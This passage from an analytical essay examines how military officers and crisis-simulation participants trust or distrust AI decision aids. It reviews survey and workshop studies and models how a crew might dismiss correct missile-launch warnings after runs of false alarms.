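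More senior officers have mostly answered questions about trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary military technology that used AI and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko varied features such as the technology's precision, its purpose, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed, then converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 1.

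Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest. That suggests the officers were partly rating whether they approved of the weapon, since an officer may be quite sure that a weapon works as designed and still object to it if it kills a thousand civilians.

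The survey didn't vary whether officers could understand the AI's reasoning. The descriptions also stated the system's precision as fact, whereas an officer on duty would have to get it from a test report or judge it from experience. The article concerns strategic-level decisions, but the scenario described a technology that Army forces had adopted in a large war, which is very different from a warning display. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes the sample as nearly 100 officers who were convenient to survey and don't represent the whole military. A 2025 study of senior British officers, which Lushenko cites, found that they weighed largely similar factors.

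Some of the officers' comments sound like reflexive distrust. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one wrote, before adding that it was a big part of the future. But Lushenko (2023) pointed out in an earlier essay, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers may back a system they distrust. An organization could therefore install a classifier with its officers' approval and then find that they disregard it, or follow it despite their doubts. The surveys can't show which would happen, because no officer had to respond to an output.

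In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe a workshop where groups that included military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times, under different conditions. Groups tended to treat the AI's output as confirmation when it agreed with them, and were more likely to set it aside than to investigate it when it disagreed. Participants thought that people who were unsure of themselves might rely on the AI instead.

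This evidence is weak because Pogrebna and Paul rely largely on participants' own reflections, some of which concerned what real leaders would do. Still, the pattern is plausible and partly defensible. An alarm is more likely to be false when there are good reasons to think that no attack is coming, and Petrov reasoned in much this way. Treating the AI's agreement as confirmation is harder to defend when the AI has worked from the same intelligence as the group.

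Selective trust of this kind would be dangerous both in calm periods and in crises. In a calm period, officers who expect no attack would dismiss false alarms, but they would also dismiss warnings of a real surprise attack. In a crisis, they would be more likely to believe both real warnings and false alarms.

### One cause for both reactions?

Deference and distrust may both arise because people can't tell a machine's good outputs from its bad ones. They therefore accept the same share of each, anywhere from none to all, and recent experience may determine that share. The same person might defer after a run of successes and reject nearly everything after a few failures.

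Treating all outputs alike can be perfectly sensible. If p is the share of alarms that are real, a person with no other evidence should act on an alarm when

p × cost of ignoring a real launch > (1 − p) × cost of acting on a false alarm

With the earlier figure of 29 percent, that means acting on every alarm if ignoring a real launch is more than about 2.4 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, and acting on none otherwise. A small change in the estimate of p can move a person from one policy to the other.

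Recent experience should usually have little effect on a person's estimate of a classifier's accuracy. If the classifier has judged 950 of 1,000 tracks correctly, one more mistake lowers its record from 95.0 to 94.9 percent. A person who stops using it at that point is overreacting, unless the mistake reveals a new kind of fault.

The chemical-plant experiments, in which far fewer students ignored unreliable alarms when they could check them, are probably the best support for this account. It would also explain why people are drawn to algorithms at first but put off after seeing them err. It fits the breast radiologists, who had seen years of false marks, and the participants in the nuclear-launch simulation, who rarely followed the AI after seeing it fail.

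How people respond to a failure also seems to depend on whether they can check the aid's output. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could not test a particular forecast, and many abandoned the model. The students in the simulated spacecraft, who could open the readings, checked more thoroughly after an early failure and still benefited from the aid when it was right. The tasks were very different, but if the difference in response is real, it is a strong argument for keeping underlying data available, because a crew that has just seen its classifier fail could then check the data more closely.

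Several findings don't fit this account. Many of the spacecraft students and radiologists had the evidence in front of them and followed wrong outputs anyway, so people can defer even when they are able to check. People are also more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust it slightly, though this gives them no new way to recognize its errors. They seem to want some control over the result. The account also can't explain why people forgive their own forecasting errors more readily than a model's. Nor can it explain why the professionals in Logg and colleagues' study discounted an algorithm that hadn't failed them, unless they were drawing on experience with other algorithms. The groups in the nuclear workshop sorted outputs by whether they agreed with them, rather than accepting or rejecting them all.

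So the account seems roughly right for people who have only a score to go on, but it doesn't explain deference and distrust in general. A fairly simple experiment could test it. Half of the participants would see the underlying data, and half of each group would see the machine fail early on. Everyone would then judge both right and wrong outputs. If the account is correct, the early failure should make people without the data reject right and wrong outputs more often, by about the same amount, while people with the data should mainly reject more of the wrong ones. None of the studies described here combines all of these conditions.

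### Discarding a correct warning

A crew that relied on recent experience would lose faith in a good classifier quite often. On the earlier figures, the classifier would sound about 220 alarms a year, of which about 64 would be real. If real and false alarms came in random order, a run of five or more false ones would begin about 11 times a year, even if the classifier was working properly. If the crew dismissed the alarm that followed the fifth false one in each run, it would dismiss about three real launches a year.

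Most of those would be tests or satellite launches, so dismissing them would do no harm. The crew might even consider its skepticism a success, since about 70 percent of the alarms it dismissed this way would be false. It would have little reason to change the habit before a launch that mattered.

A radar might still detect an attacking missile after the crew had dismissed the infrared alarm, but on the earlier estimates for Soviet sensors, waiting for the radar could use up half the available time. Officers who no longer believed the infrared classifier would also have only the radar's report, and the two-sensor rule, which is meant to protect them from false alarms, would give them a reason to doubt a real attack warning. The crew at Buckley could confirm the radar's report by looking at the infrared detections directly, if they still had access to them and were used to checking them.
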